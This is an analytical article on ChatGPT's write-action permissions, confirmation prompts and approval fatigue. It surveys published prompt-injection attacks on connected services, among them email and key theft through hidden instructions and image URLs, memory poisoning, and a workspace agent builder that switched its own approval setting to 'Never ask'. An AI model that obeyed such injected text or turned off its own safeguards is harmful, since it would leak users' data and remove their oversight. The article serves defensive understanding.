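The switches can also fail. OpenAI once reported on its status page that write actions for some workspace connectors had switched off automatically, and it told administrators how to turn them back on. That fault interrupted work but didn't change anyone's data. A fault that switched actions on would be more serious, and confirmations would then be one of the few remaining safeguards.

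### When a custom server changes its tools

Because of the frozen snapshot, a custom server's new tool definitions reach a workspace only after an administrator accepts them.

If the developer of the Acme project-management server adds an optional `reason` input to `archive_project`, the snapshot won't include it, but calls in the old form may still work. If the developer makes `reason` required, those calls can fail. OpenAI doesn't alert the administrator when this happens, and the error message doesn't prompt the member to report it.

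To accept the change, the administrator refreshes the tool list. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, ChatGPT shows her what has changed in each existing tool and leaves new tools off. When OpenAI introduced these controls in November 2025, it specified that a modified action keeps its previous state, so if `archive_project` was on before the rewrite, it stays on. Reviewing the changes is her best chance to notice that a familiar tool now takes, say, a summary of the conversation as an input.

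In developer mode on a personal account, the user refreshes the app herself, so no second person reviews the change.

### From asking about every write to asking about risky ones

Developer mode, from September 2025, distinguished read actions from write actions and required confirmation for writes by default. Users could expand any tool call to see the full JSON sent to and received from the server. They could also have ChatGPT remember their decision about a tool for the rest of the conversation. The prompts returned if they started a new conversation or refreshed the page.

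A remembered approval applied to the tool, whatever its inputs. If a user checked a `send_email` call that sent a note to a colleague and let ChatGPT remember her approval, it also covered a later email to a stranger in the same conversation. OpenAI advised users to let ChatGPT remember approvals only if they trusted the application to make further changes without asking them.

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI introduced app permissions for Enterprise and Edu workspaces, replacing a setting called "Action consent". Under the default, "Important actions", ChatGPT could read from apps without asking but had to ask before actions that might have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Personal accounts received similar choices ten days later.

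OpenAI has since renamed the options. It hasn't published a conversion table, but their descriptions match up as follows:

| Name in June and July 2026 | Name in November 2026 | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Always ask | Asks before reading or changing anything |
| Any changes | Allow read actions | Reads freely, asks before any change |
| Important actions | Allow low-risk actions | Approves low-risk actions itself; may ask about or refuse the rest |
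| Never ask | Allow all actions | Performs supported actions without further prompts |

The description of the third option is less firm than it was in June, when "Important actions" meant that ChatGPT asked before an important action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* now says that higher-risk actions under "Allow low-risk actions" "may require confirmation or be denied". Denial is stricter than a prompt, but "may" leaves open the possibility that ChatGPT takes a higher-risk action without asking.

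"Allow low-risk actions" is the current default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's release notes of 14 September 2026. OpenAI's help pages also list it as the default unless an account, workspace, app or connection setting overrides it. Users can't choose "Allow all actions" for a whole account from the standard menu, though they may find it for a single app or connected account.

In developer mode in September 2025, ChatGPT by default asked for confirmation before every write action through a custom server. In late 2026, it asks by default only when it judges the action risky enough.

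OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about whether this applies to custom servers. Its security whitepaper of June 2026 describes write operations on them as "designed to always require explicit user confirmation". In its help article on custom servers, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may ask", depending on the app permission and the action's context. The two statements can't both be true if ChatGPT makes low-risk writes without asking. The help article is the better guide to late 2026 because it is more recent and describes the current settings. A company that relied on the whitepaper when it approved a custom server should check which permission its workspace uses.

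The Health feature lets users connect medical records and Apple Health data. Since 14 September, new Health connections have followed the user's general plugin permission. If the user has never changed that permission, ChatGPT can use connected health data whenever it is relevant, without asking each time. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow this. ChatGPT still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan based on the data to a running partner.

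The figure is decent evidence that most people don't want a prompt every time ChatGPT looks up their blood pressure. It doesn't show that the other users, possibly more than a quarter, are happy with the new default, although anyone who has set their general permission to "Always ask" will still get prompts. The figure also concerns data that people had deliberately connected for ChatGPT to use, so it isn't evidence of how many would let ChatGPT send or delete things without asking.

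Users can also loosen the rules from the approval card. The card names the app, describes the proposed action, and may include an option to allow future low-risk actions from the same account. On some personal connections, it may include an "Always allow" option for supported actions. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need an additional safety review. "Always allow" has no stated end, whereas the longest approval in developer mode in 2025 lasted one conversation.

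Workspace agents follow different rules. An agent's builder decides which actions it can take and when it must ask first, so a colleague who runs it relies on the builder's judgement as well as the workspace's policies.

### Four requests under four settings

Suppose a user with a personal account asks ChatGPT to read her inbox, save a draft reply, email someone outside her company and delete a file. The apps support all four actions, she has granted the necessary scopes, and no other setting interferes. "Open" marks the cells where OpenAI's documents don't give a definite answer.

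| Request | Always ask | Allow read actions | Allow low-risk actions (default) | Allow all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an inbox | Asks | No prompt | Normally no prompt | No prompt |
| Save a draft | Asks | Asks | **Open:** a private draft seems low-risk, but OpenAI lists creating a record among actions that may need review | No prompt |
| Email an outsider | Asks | Asks | Probably asks or refuses | **Open:** the setting removes the prompt, but a safety check or a separate "send" step may remain |
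| Delete a file | Asks | Asks | Probably asks or refuses; **open** for a file she could restore from the bin | **Open:** the setting removes the prompt, but a safety check may still stop it |

ChatGPT can refuse any of these requests under any setting if one of OpenAI's safety protections blocks it, so "asks" means that the user gets a prompt unless ChatGPT refuses.

OpenAI has published little about what counts as low-risk. Its examples of actions that may need extra review include sending messages, creating, editing or deleting files and records, changing access settings, making purchases and sharing sensitive information. Those cover nearly everything people would want ChatGPT to do in another service, and OpenAI gives no example of a low-risk write. If every action on the list always led to a prompt, "Allow low-risk actions" would be almost the same as "Allow read actions", so some writes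 must go through without a prompt. Users find out which ones by trying them.

It is clearer whether ChatGPT has to ask before emailing an outsider, because the running-partner example is almost the same case. Under "Allow all actions" this becomes uncertain again, because OpenAI hasn't explained whether the setting also removes the step in which the user chooses to send a finished draft.

"Allow read actions" is the most predictable setting for someone who wants to approve every change. ChatGPT still has to recognise which tools make changes, which depends partly on the `readOnlyHint` label, but the user doesn't have to guess how ChatGPT rates the risk of a draft.

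### How closely people read what they approve

A confirmation protects users only if they notice when something is wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts.

That number alone doesn't show carelessness. If 97 of every 100 proposed commands are fine, a perfectly attentive programmer would approve 97 of them. To distinguish attention from habit, researchers have to include requests that people ought to refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study from August 2026, gave each participant 18 agent actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went too far. Bad requests were therefore far more common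 than in most people's ordinary use, which may have kept participants more alert than usual.

Anthropic also tested how well human reviewers catch dangerous commands. Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

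Anthropic has an interest in this result because it used the comparison to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts by default in August 2026. The catch rates also don't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. But even if people's true catch rate were three times what Anthropic measured, they would still have missed more than half of the dangerous commands.

The decline over a session fits what engineers call approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt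 didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a programmer who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the file contains, but the prompt doesn't show that code.

ChatGPT users may do better than these programmers, because an email is easier to judge than a command. A user can easily see that a message is going to the wrong person, but may not notice that an ordinary-looking email contains a link with private data in its URL, or that changing a customer's status to "closed" will also send an invoice.

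A prompt about a single action can also hide the combined effect of several. Reading a salary file, saving a summary and sharing a folder may each look reasonable, but together they publish the salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem in which 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions. The simplest of its four screens omits the action's inputs. The fullest shows the inputs and the relevant policy, and links the request to earlier steps and their combined consequences. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's card as showing the app and the proposed action, which makes it closer to the simplest screen.

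There are no comparable figures for ChatGPT's own confirmations, but at least some of its users have fallen into the same habit. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user with a Notion task list describes approving the same kind of property update every time and asks OpenAI for a way to make the approval last. The request is sensible, since changing a task's status is rarely dangerous. But someone who has clicked "Allow" on two hundred status changes is less likely to notice if the next prompt is for an edit that overwrites the wrong page.

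### How small misses add up

Even a careful reader's mistakes accumulate. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and don't estimate the real risk.

Suppose an office worker answers 20 confirmations a day on 250 working days, or 5,000 a year. One in 1,000 proposes something harmful, so she sees five harmful requests a year. She reads closely and misses only 5% of them. The number of harmful actions she should expect to approve in a year is

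5,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.25,

or one every four years. The chance that she approves at least one in any given year is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.05)^5,000 ≈ 22%.

An organisation with 200 employees like her should expect about 50 harmful approvals a year. If she missed harmful requests as often as the people in Anthropic's test did, she would approve about four of the five she receives.

The calculation treats each prompt as independent, so it overstates how well the safeguard protects against a deliberate attacker. An attacker can send the same malicious email to all 200 employees and needs only one of them to click "Allow". The attacker can also reword the email and try again the next day.

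### Whether fewer prompts would work better

A good argument for OpenAI's move towards asking only about riskier actions is that people may read the remaining prompts if ChatGPT stops asking about trivial changes. Whether this makes them safer depends on how many harmful actions ChatGPT wrongly treats as low-risk, because it takes those without asking.

Take the same worker and her five harmful requests a year, but suppose that 5,000 prompts have worn her out and she now misses half, or 2.5 a year. She switches to a setting that shows her only 500 prompts, and with more attention for each she misses 20%. If ChatGPT wrongly waves through 10% of the harmful actions, the share that gets past both ChatGPT and her is

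0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28,

or 1.4 a year, a clear improvement. If ChatGPT waves through 40%, the share is 0.52, or 2.6 a year, and she is slightly worse off than before. With these numbers the two arrangements break even when ChatGPT misjudges 37.5% of harmful actions.

Anthropic's data partly supports this argument. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual prompts, but according to Hyrax they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. People evidently engage with questions that are rarer and more meaningful. Still, a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

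The figures from within a session are more direct evidence. People caught about three times as many dangerous commands early on as they did after 50 prompts, so cutting the number of prompts should help. But even early on they missed about five out of six, which suggests a limit to how much it can help. Some of those misses probably come from prompts that don't show what an action will do, and asking less often won't fix those prompts.

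OpenAI's guides to app permissions don't give an error rate for ChatGPT's judgement of risk. A user who doesn't want to rely on that judgement can make some of the decisions herself by setting a different permission for each connected account. She might choose "Allow read actions" for her work mailbox, where a wrong email could lose her a client, and leave the default on the app that holds her reading list.

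## OpenAI's warnings about write access

OpenAI named the main dangers of write access when it announced plugins on 23 March 2023. The announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, warned that plugins could take "harmful or unintended actions", that the model might take mistaken or misaligned actions in new areas, and that plugins could help people defraud or mislead others.

Before the launch, people inside and outside OpenAI red-teamed the system, attacking it to find its weaknesses. They found that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information sent to them. OpenAI responded by restricting risky behaviour, showing users more clearly when a plugin was running, and releasing plugins gradually. It limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, so the plugin couldn't submit forms. Less than two months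 later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT leak a user's email through two other plugins (Willison, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, 2023).

### "Powerful but dangerous"

When OpenAI launched developer mode in September 2025, it called the feature "powerful but dangerous". VentureBeat quoted the company at the time as saying the feature was "intended for developers who understand how to safely configure and test connectors". OpenAI told users to watch for prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information.

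The 2023 announcement, including the red-teamers' findings, had covered all three. The change was that users could now connect any server, including ones OpenAI had never seen. The developer mode page leaves out the 2023 concern about fraudsters and describes the user only as a possible victim.

**Prompt injection.** Write actions let an injected instruction do damage directly, for example by deleting a folder, or send data to an attacker. OpenAI's guidance on the risks of MCP describes an attack in which text from one server gets ChatGPT to fetch sensitive data and send it to the attacker through a customer-support system on another server. Neither server has to be malicious. Any change the attacker can see, such as a comment on a public GitHub page, can also carry the data out.

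**Model mistakes.** ChatGPT can make a wrong change even when no attacker is involved. For example, if Acme holds two projects called Riverside, one finished and one active, ChatGPT might archive the active one by mistake. To leave the model less to guess, OpenAI suggests that users name the app and the tool, rule out alternatives, and specify the order of steps. One of its sample requests, for opening a pull request on GitHub, ends "Do not push directly to main", which tells ChatGPT not to change the official version of the code directly. Such wording probably helps, but it can't stop ChatGPT from making the change anyway. If the server has a tool that can change the official version, switching that tool off in the app's settings is safer than asking the model not to use it.

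The operator of a **malicious server** can collect private data through the inputs its tools request, as in the flight-booking example, or plant instructions in the results. OpenAI advises users to choose official servers but concedes that few exist, so it also allows for servers run by another organisation, provided the user has checked how that organisation handles data. According to JikGuard's *ChatGPT now supports MCP for business data access, but safety risks remain*, OpenAI was already advising people to avoid unofficial servers when the feature was for retrieving company data.

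OpenAI's June 2026 security whitepaper warns administrators of a fourth danger, that a custom app's own panel in the chat could mislead someone into clicking something unsafe.

### Why trusting the developer is not enough

OpenAI's MCP guidance describes six scenarios and assesses whether trusting the server's developer keeps the user safe in each. Trust isn't enough in four of them, because the attack comes in the content the server returns or through a different server. It doesn't necessarily help in a fifth, where a tool asks for excessive inputs, because an honest developer may want data the user would rather not share. OpenAI considers trust mostly sufficient only in the sixth, where data leaks through read actions.

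This is candid, and it corrects the natural assumption that a reputable company's server must be safe to connect. OpenAI therefore tells users not to connect a custom server that could contain malicious or untrusted input, even if they trust its developer. This advice is hard to follow because nearly every mailbox, support queue and public code repository contains text from strangers. Anyone who followed it strictly would have to give up many of the services most worth connecting. The Gmail and Outlook apps in OpenAI's own directory also expose users to strangers' text. OpenAI reviews those apps, but it can't review the emails users will receive later.

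In November 2026 the guidance, like the whitepaper, still said that users would have to confirm every write manually before it happened. But OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records that since June users have been able to limit these prompts to important changes.

The whitepaper, written for organisations, describes developer mode more mildly, as "powerful and intended for developers", without the words "but dangerous", though the next paragraph lists the same dangers. OpenAI "does not vet or certify" custom apps, but it does screen their prompts, block domains it knows to be malicious, check actions that can write and moderate tool calls. These measures don't depend on anybody reading a warning. The whitepaper also describes parameter constraints, which an Enterprise administrator can use, for example, to let ChatGPT send email only to addresses at approved domains. An injected instruction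 to email an outsider would then fail even if the user clicked "Allow".

### A label and a tick box

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI began putting a standard "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the label marks network-related features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once safeguards have improved enough for general use.

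According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers labelled features as optional early access, outside the standard representations and warranties that cover its generally available services. OpenAI says users should turn them on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. The label therefore warns customers of a danger and also reduces what OpenAI promises them if something goes wrong. OpenAI's only worked example is internet access for Codex, which doesn't help users work out which of their connected apps the label covers.

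OpenAI's page on developer mode carried the label in June 2026, but the label no longer appears in the page's text from September. The change may reflect a new page design rather than a decision that the feature had become safe, because OpenAI kept the sentence describing it as dangerous.

Users now tick a box marked "I understand and want to continue" for each custom server. This has one clear advantage over the single developer mode switch, because users see the warning while they are deciding about a particular server and can still back out.

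The warning is weaker because it comes before the user sees the server's tools. In OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin*, the user enters the address, sets up the login, reads the warning and ticks a box to declare that she understands the risk. She reviews the tools that ChatGPT has found on the server only after she creates the plugin, so she ticks the box before seeing whether the server offers one search tool or forty tools that delete things. She can still decide not to install the plugin, but the warning would be more informative if it came after the list and pointed out the tools that can write.

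### Lockdown Mode

Together with the labels, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the ways data can leave ChatGPT but also disables some useful features. It was first available to Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers workspaces, and OpenAI aimed it at a small group of people such as executives and security teams. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

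With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages. It can't run deep research or agent mode, download files for analysis, or let code written in its Canvas editor reach the network. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect memory, manual file uploads, conversation sharing or Codex's network access.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting targets the last step of data theft, when the data is sent to the attacker. The setting doesn't stop injected instructions from reaching the model. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, but it would have fewer ways to send the file's contents anywhere.

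Whether Lockdown Mode stops apps from writing depends on the account. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that, as of June, the setting blocked connector write actions for personal and self-serve Business accounts. By December, OpenAI had narrowed its description to say that the setting blocks app write actions when they "conflict with its security protections". OpenAI doesn't list the actions that conflict, so a user can't tell in advance whether saving a private draft will work.

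In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every app. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain available, and OpenAI advises them to judge a write by who can see its effect:

- OpenAI recommends against any action by an untrusted app, and against writes by a trusted app if the administrator can't confirm that an attacker won't see the result.
- It rates writes by a trusted app as medium risk if only trusted people can see the result.
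- It also puts reads by trusted apps in the medium group, but considers them less risky than writes.

This test is sensible for leaks, since an attacker may find sensitive information in a comment on a public page but can't read a note in a private notebook. It works poorly for destructive mistakes, because a mistaken deletion does just as much harm in a folder that only colleagues can see. An administrator could follow the advice exactly and still leave her team exposed to such mistakes, which are the second of the three dangers listed on the developer mode page.

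Personal users can also turn the setting off for a single chat, which is convenient but makes it easy to drop the protection when it gets in the way. In June, according to VPNCentral's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Limits Web Access to Reduce Prompt Injection Data Theft*, turning on Lockdown Mode turned off developer mode, and vice versa. OpenAI's current article doesn't mention this. Since people can now add custom servers without developer mode, that rule alone would no longer prevent them from using custom servers in Lockdown Mode.

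### Who is responsible for what

OpenAI's warnings also divide up the work of keeping a connection safe, although no single document sets out the whole division.

| Who | What OpenAI's documents assign to them |
|---|---|
| The server's developer | Request only the access the server needs, make sure users understand when they grant write access, and assume injected instructions will arrive |
| The organisation | Verify that a custom server is safe and appropriate before publishing it, and that it meets the organisation's legal requirements |
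| The user | Connect only servers she knows and trusts, and check each write action for mistakes and private data |
| OpenAI | Review directory apps, test and monitor the system, warn about write actions, and disable apps it suspects are malicious |

The organisation bears the largest share of responsibility. OpenAI tells administrators that they are responsible for vetting custom apps, whether they built them or got them from someone else. Even when OpenAI has reviewed an app, the organisation must decide whether it is appropriate for its own use. Suppliers repeat this warning. Boomi, whose software connects business systems, tells its customers in nearly the same words that they are responsible for verifying the server.

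Much of this is reasonable, since only a hospital can decide whether its appointment records may go to a particular supplier, and OpenAI can't inspect every private server. But an administrator who can judge whether access is "appropriate" is still badly placed to judge whether it is safe. She can read the tool descriptions and run test requests, but she usually can't see the server's code. She also can't measure how often ChatGPT will obey an instruction hidden in an email or choose the wrong record. Two of the three dangers in OpenAI's warning, prompt injection and model mistakes, arise largely from how the model behaves, and OpenAI is the only party in the table that can change the model.

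Personal accounts don't belong to an organisation, so a Plus subscriber who added a custom server in 2025 had to choose and vet it herself, approve its actions and bear the loss if she judged wrongly.

### Whether the warnings help

In the Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's launch page, Simon Willison called developer mode dangerous and wondered how many people would turn it on without understanding the full risk. He acknowledged that OpenAI had given many warnings, but doubted that users would take much notice of them. He thought most people experimenting with MCP still didn't understand prompt injection.

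Others disagreed. One commenter pointed out that the warning was in the opening paragraph and told critics to let "doers do". Willison replied that he wanted them to do it "with their eyes open". Another commenter suggested that hiding the switch in the settings would at least reduce accidental use. OpenAI argued more fully for choice when it introduced the Elevated Risk labels, saying that some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide for themselves, especially where their private data is involved.

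The argument for choice is strong for a programmer who connects a server she wrote to a test account. She knows what the tools do, she loses little if they fail, and a ban would deprive her of something useful. The argument is much weaker for someone who follows an online guide, pastes in an address and ticks the box. The tick records agreement but doesn't test understanding, and another commenter remarked at launch that most people would think they understood.

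More warnings wouldn't necessarily help users. In *This warning will scare some users*, a post on OpenAI's forum about custom GPTs, a user complained that notices about sending data would worry non-technical people, and asked for one consent per connected account. The complaint has some merit because people tend to stop reading prompts they see too often, but a single consent would be too little for a tool that can delete files.

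A warning is more useful when the reader can act on it. Someone who reads "powerful but dangerous" knows to be careful, but not how. None of these warnings includes a figure for how often attacks succeed or how often the model makes a destructive mistake, so readers can't weigh the danger against the time they would save. Anyone can follow OpenAI's advice to use the Stripe server that Stripe hosts, even without knowing what prompt injection is. But that advice, like the six scenarios, appears in a guide to building MCP servers, which people who only want to connect one have little reason to open.

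Developer mode had the same mismatch from the start. OpenAI meant it for developers, but any Plus subscriber could switch it on, and OpenAI didn't check whether they had programming experience. *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT*, the forum post that announced the feature, described its read and write support and linked to the documentation, but had no warning of its own. If OpenAI has since limited custom write access to workspaces, as its newer help article indicates, fewer people can now turn it on by themselves.

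In a workspace, OpenAI shows risk warnings to administrators and owners when they enable apps that can write, but the members who use those apps are often the ones exposed to the danger. OpenAI's help article doesn't mention a similar warning for them. A malicious email will probably arrive in a member's inbox, and if ChatGPT asks for confirmation, that member has to notice that something is wrong.

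## Attacks and accidents shown through connected services

Security researchers have attacked ChatGPT in many of the ways OpenAI warned about, generally in staged tests. Most published attacks only read data from the linked service, partly because OpenAI's own connectors could do little else until December 2025. A smaller number used write actions.

Radware, Zenity and EdisonWatch, which published several of these attacks, all offer software to defend against them. The flaws were still real, and OpenAI fixed the ones that Radware and Zenity reported. But because researchers refine an attack until it works before publishing it, a demonstration is good evidence that the attack was possible, but not of how often a real attacker would have succeeded.

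### Theft with read access alone

On 19 May 2023 Willison drew attention to an attack by Johann Rehberger that used two of the 2023 plugins to steal email. As *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes it, the victim asks ChatGPT to open a web page containing the attacker's instructions. ChatGPT follows them and fetches the latest email through a plugin from Zapier, a company that links online services. It summarises the email in 20 words, adds the summary to a web address that the attacker controls, and opens that address, which sends the attacker the summary without changing anything in the mailbox.

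Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions while logged in. Without the login requirement, an attacker could inject an instruction for ChatGPT to open the confirmation link itself.

The same weakness reappeared with connectors two years later. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, from August 2025, describes an attack on the Google Drive connector that uses a document containing instructions in tiny white text. When the victim uploads it and asks for a summary, ChatGPT instead searches her Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and puts them into the address of an image. As soon as ChatGPT displays the image, her browser requests it and sends the keys as part of the address.

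OpenAI had anticipated this and checked image addresses before loading them, so Zenity's first attempt failed. The second attempt used an image stored on Microsoft's Azure storage service. OpenAI's check accepted the address, and the storage account's owner can log each request for the image. According to TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT*, Zenity said OpenAI patched the problem quickly.

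The victim has to upload the file, but Zenity calls the attack "0click" because she doesn't have to click anything afterwards. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the conference talk on this research, claims that an attacker who knows only someone's email address can control that person's current and future ChatGPT conversations. The step-by-step account of the Drive attack shows only the theft of keys.

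In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions, and she later asked deep research to go through that day's messages about a new employee. Deep research read the attacker's email along with a genuine one from HR, extracted an employee's name and home address, and opened a web address containing them. The attack required no upload or image. Deep research did all this on OpenAI's servers, so her employer's security equipment had no traffic to inspect, and the victim saw no sign of it.

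Radware's early failures show that ChatGPT had defences. Deep research refused a plain request to send personal data and one presented as the user's own wish. When given the attacker's address, it searched for information about the address instead of opening it. The attack eventually worked when the researchers named the browsing tool, told the model to keep trying, and presented encoding the data as a security measure. The encoding also hid the data from later checks. Radware then recorded a 100% success rate in repeated tests but did not say how many it ran. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, two weeks after Gmail became available in deep research.

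OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it was told to open. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes getting round this rule by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could then spell out the stolen text by opening one address after another, without altering any of them. Radware demonstrated this mainly with Gmail but noted that any linked service containing other people's text, such as Slack or GitHub, could deliver the instructions and supply the data.

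ZombieAgent could also persist across conversations. OpenAI didn't let ChatGPT use its memory after using a connector in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. A file the victim uploaded could therefore make ChatGPT save a rule telling it to read the attacker's email before every answer. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice. Neither change is a write action, because memory is part of ChatGPT. An attack can therefore alter memory and affect later conversations even when all of a user's apps are read-only.

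In September 2026 the security company Check Point found another way to get data out of ChatGPT. A planted instruction could make a ChatGPT session read the victim's linked Gmail and pass the contents to a different ChatGPT account (Ofonagoro, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*). *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

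OpenAI's known fixes for these thefts mostly blocked the routes by which data left ChatGPT, without keeping malicious instructions from reaching it. That is a sensible priority while nobody can reliably stop a model from following instructions in text it reads, and Lockdown Mode takes the same approach. But an assistant that can browse, show images and exchange data has many routes for leaking data, and researchers kept finding new ones.

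### Attacks that changed or sent something

In 2023, Rehberger also demonstrated an attack using a hijacked plugin with write access. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes the attack on Chat with Code, a plugin that could act in a user's GitHub account. If the victim had the plugin switched on and asked ChatGPT to open a malicious page, the page could make ChatGPT create new repositories (GitHub's project folders), steal private code, and make all the victim's private repositories public. A milder test page created one repository and added an issue (a task or bug report) to each private repository.

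OpenAI's rules at the time said it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Chat with Code did this and was still in the store. Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins. Of these, 51 used OAuth, so they could probably act for the user or see private data. He sampled a few and found more with the same weakness. He wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times over several months and got little or no response.

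OpenAI added full MCP support to ChatGPT on Wednesday, 10 September 2025, and the first public attack on write access through custom servers came within days. On 12 September, EdisonWatch's founder Eito Miyamura announced that his team had got ChatGPT to leak private email, according to a copy of his post on MEXC.

SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* describes an attack that requires only the victim's email address. The attacker sends her a calendar invitation containing instructions for ChatGPT, and she doesn't have to accept it. When she asks ChatGPT to check her calendar and help her prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invitation, searches her inbox for sensitive information and emails it to the attacker. OpenAI's own Gmail connector couldn't send email at the time, so the attack depended on developer mode.

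The victim also had to approve ChatGPT's actions, but Miyamura expected people to "click approve, approve, approve". A careful user would have a fair chance of stopping this attack, since a request to email a stranger has no obvious connection to planning her day. But human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so some users would probably approve the request. EdisonWatch didn't report the finding to OpenAI because it considered the weakness already known and common to many AI products.

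On 23 July, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) disclosed AgentForger, an attack that removed the approvals. It exploited the builder that lets people set up workspace agents by describing them in ordinary language. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* explains that a link to the builder could include a request, which the builder carried out as soon as the page opened. The victim had to click the link once while logged in, with access to workspace agents and at least one app already connected.

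In Zenity's test, the builder created an agent and attached the apps that the victim had linked earlier, so no new consent screen appeared. It switched Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask". It published the agent and gave it several hourly schedules, staggered so that it ran every five minutes. Finally, it started a preview, which ran the agent on the victim's real accounts.

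From then on, the attacker could give the agent orders by emailing the victim. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* reports that, when the researchers tested this, the agent mapped the organisation's staff and projects. It also found a merger document, a board presentation about planned job cuts and a file with employees' pay, collected passwords from Slack, and emailed what it found to the attacker. It sent colleagues a Teams message in the victim's name, asking them to confirm their login on a fake Microsoft page. Other tests included a request to approve a transfer of $242,500. In another scenario, Zenity used phishing to create more compromised agents.

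TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the request, which blocks the one-click route. But Zenity had also attributed the problem to the builder changing its own approval settings if the text it was carrying out included instructions to do so. Removing the link feature doesn't by itself fix this. If hostile text reached the builder by another route, the confirmations would protect the user only if the user alone could switch them off.

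### What write access adds

The table lists the attacks on ChatGPT whose steps researchers published. The last column gives the dates each attack was reported and fixed, where known.

| Attack | Linked service | What the victim did | Write action in that service | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft through Zapier, May 2023 | Email | Had ChatGPT open a web page | No | Zapier added a confirmation |
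| AgentFlayer | Google Drive | Uploaded a file | No | OpenAI patched it |
| ShadowLeak | Gmail | Asked for research on her email | No | 18 June to early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | Mainly Gmail | Asked for help with Gmail, or uploaded a file | No | 26 September to 16 December 2025 |
| Chat with Code, 2023 | GitHub | Had ChatGPT open a web page | Yes | OpenAI removed the plugin |
| Calendar invitation, September 2025 | Calendar and email | Asked about her day and approved the actions | Yes | No report to OpenAI |
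| AgentForger | Outlook, Slack, Teams and others | Clicked a link | Yes | 4 to 8 June 2026 |

The read-only attacks were worse than Miyamura's in one respect, because the victim got no prompt that she could have declined. Someone who refused every write action in the summer of 2025 was still exposed to ShadowLeak if she used deep research with Gmail.

With write access, an attacker can also **change or delete records**. Making a private repository public exposes all of its code at once, which is faster than extracting it a few words at a time. The owner can make the repository private again but can't recall copies people have already made. None of the attacks in the table deleted anything, but SecurityWeek notes that researchers at SafeBreach used a similar calendar attack against Google's Gemini to delete events and control home appliances. A ChatGPT user whose linked calendar allows deletion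 faces the same kind of risk.

**Messages sent in the user's name** can harm people who may never have used ChatGPT. In Zenity's test, the Teams message requesting a login came from a real employee's account, so a colleague would have less reason to doubt it than a request from a stranger.

ZombieAgent could collect addresses from the victim's inbox, but the attacker's own server had to send the next round of emails. An agent that can send messages could spread the attack itself. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI found prompt injections that spread this way with GPT-Red, its internal system for attacking its own models. Agents in simulated environments copied the hostile text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation and plans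 to train future models against such copying. Outside commentators advised companies to limit which agents have write tools.

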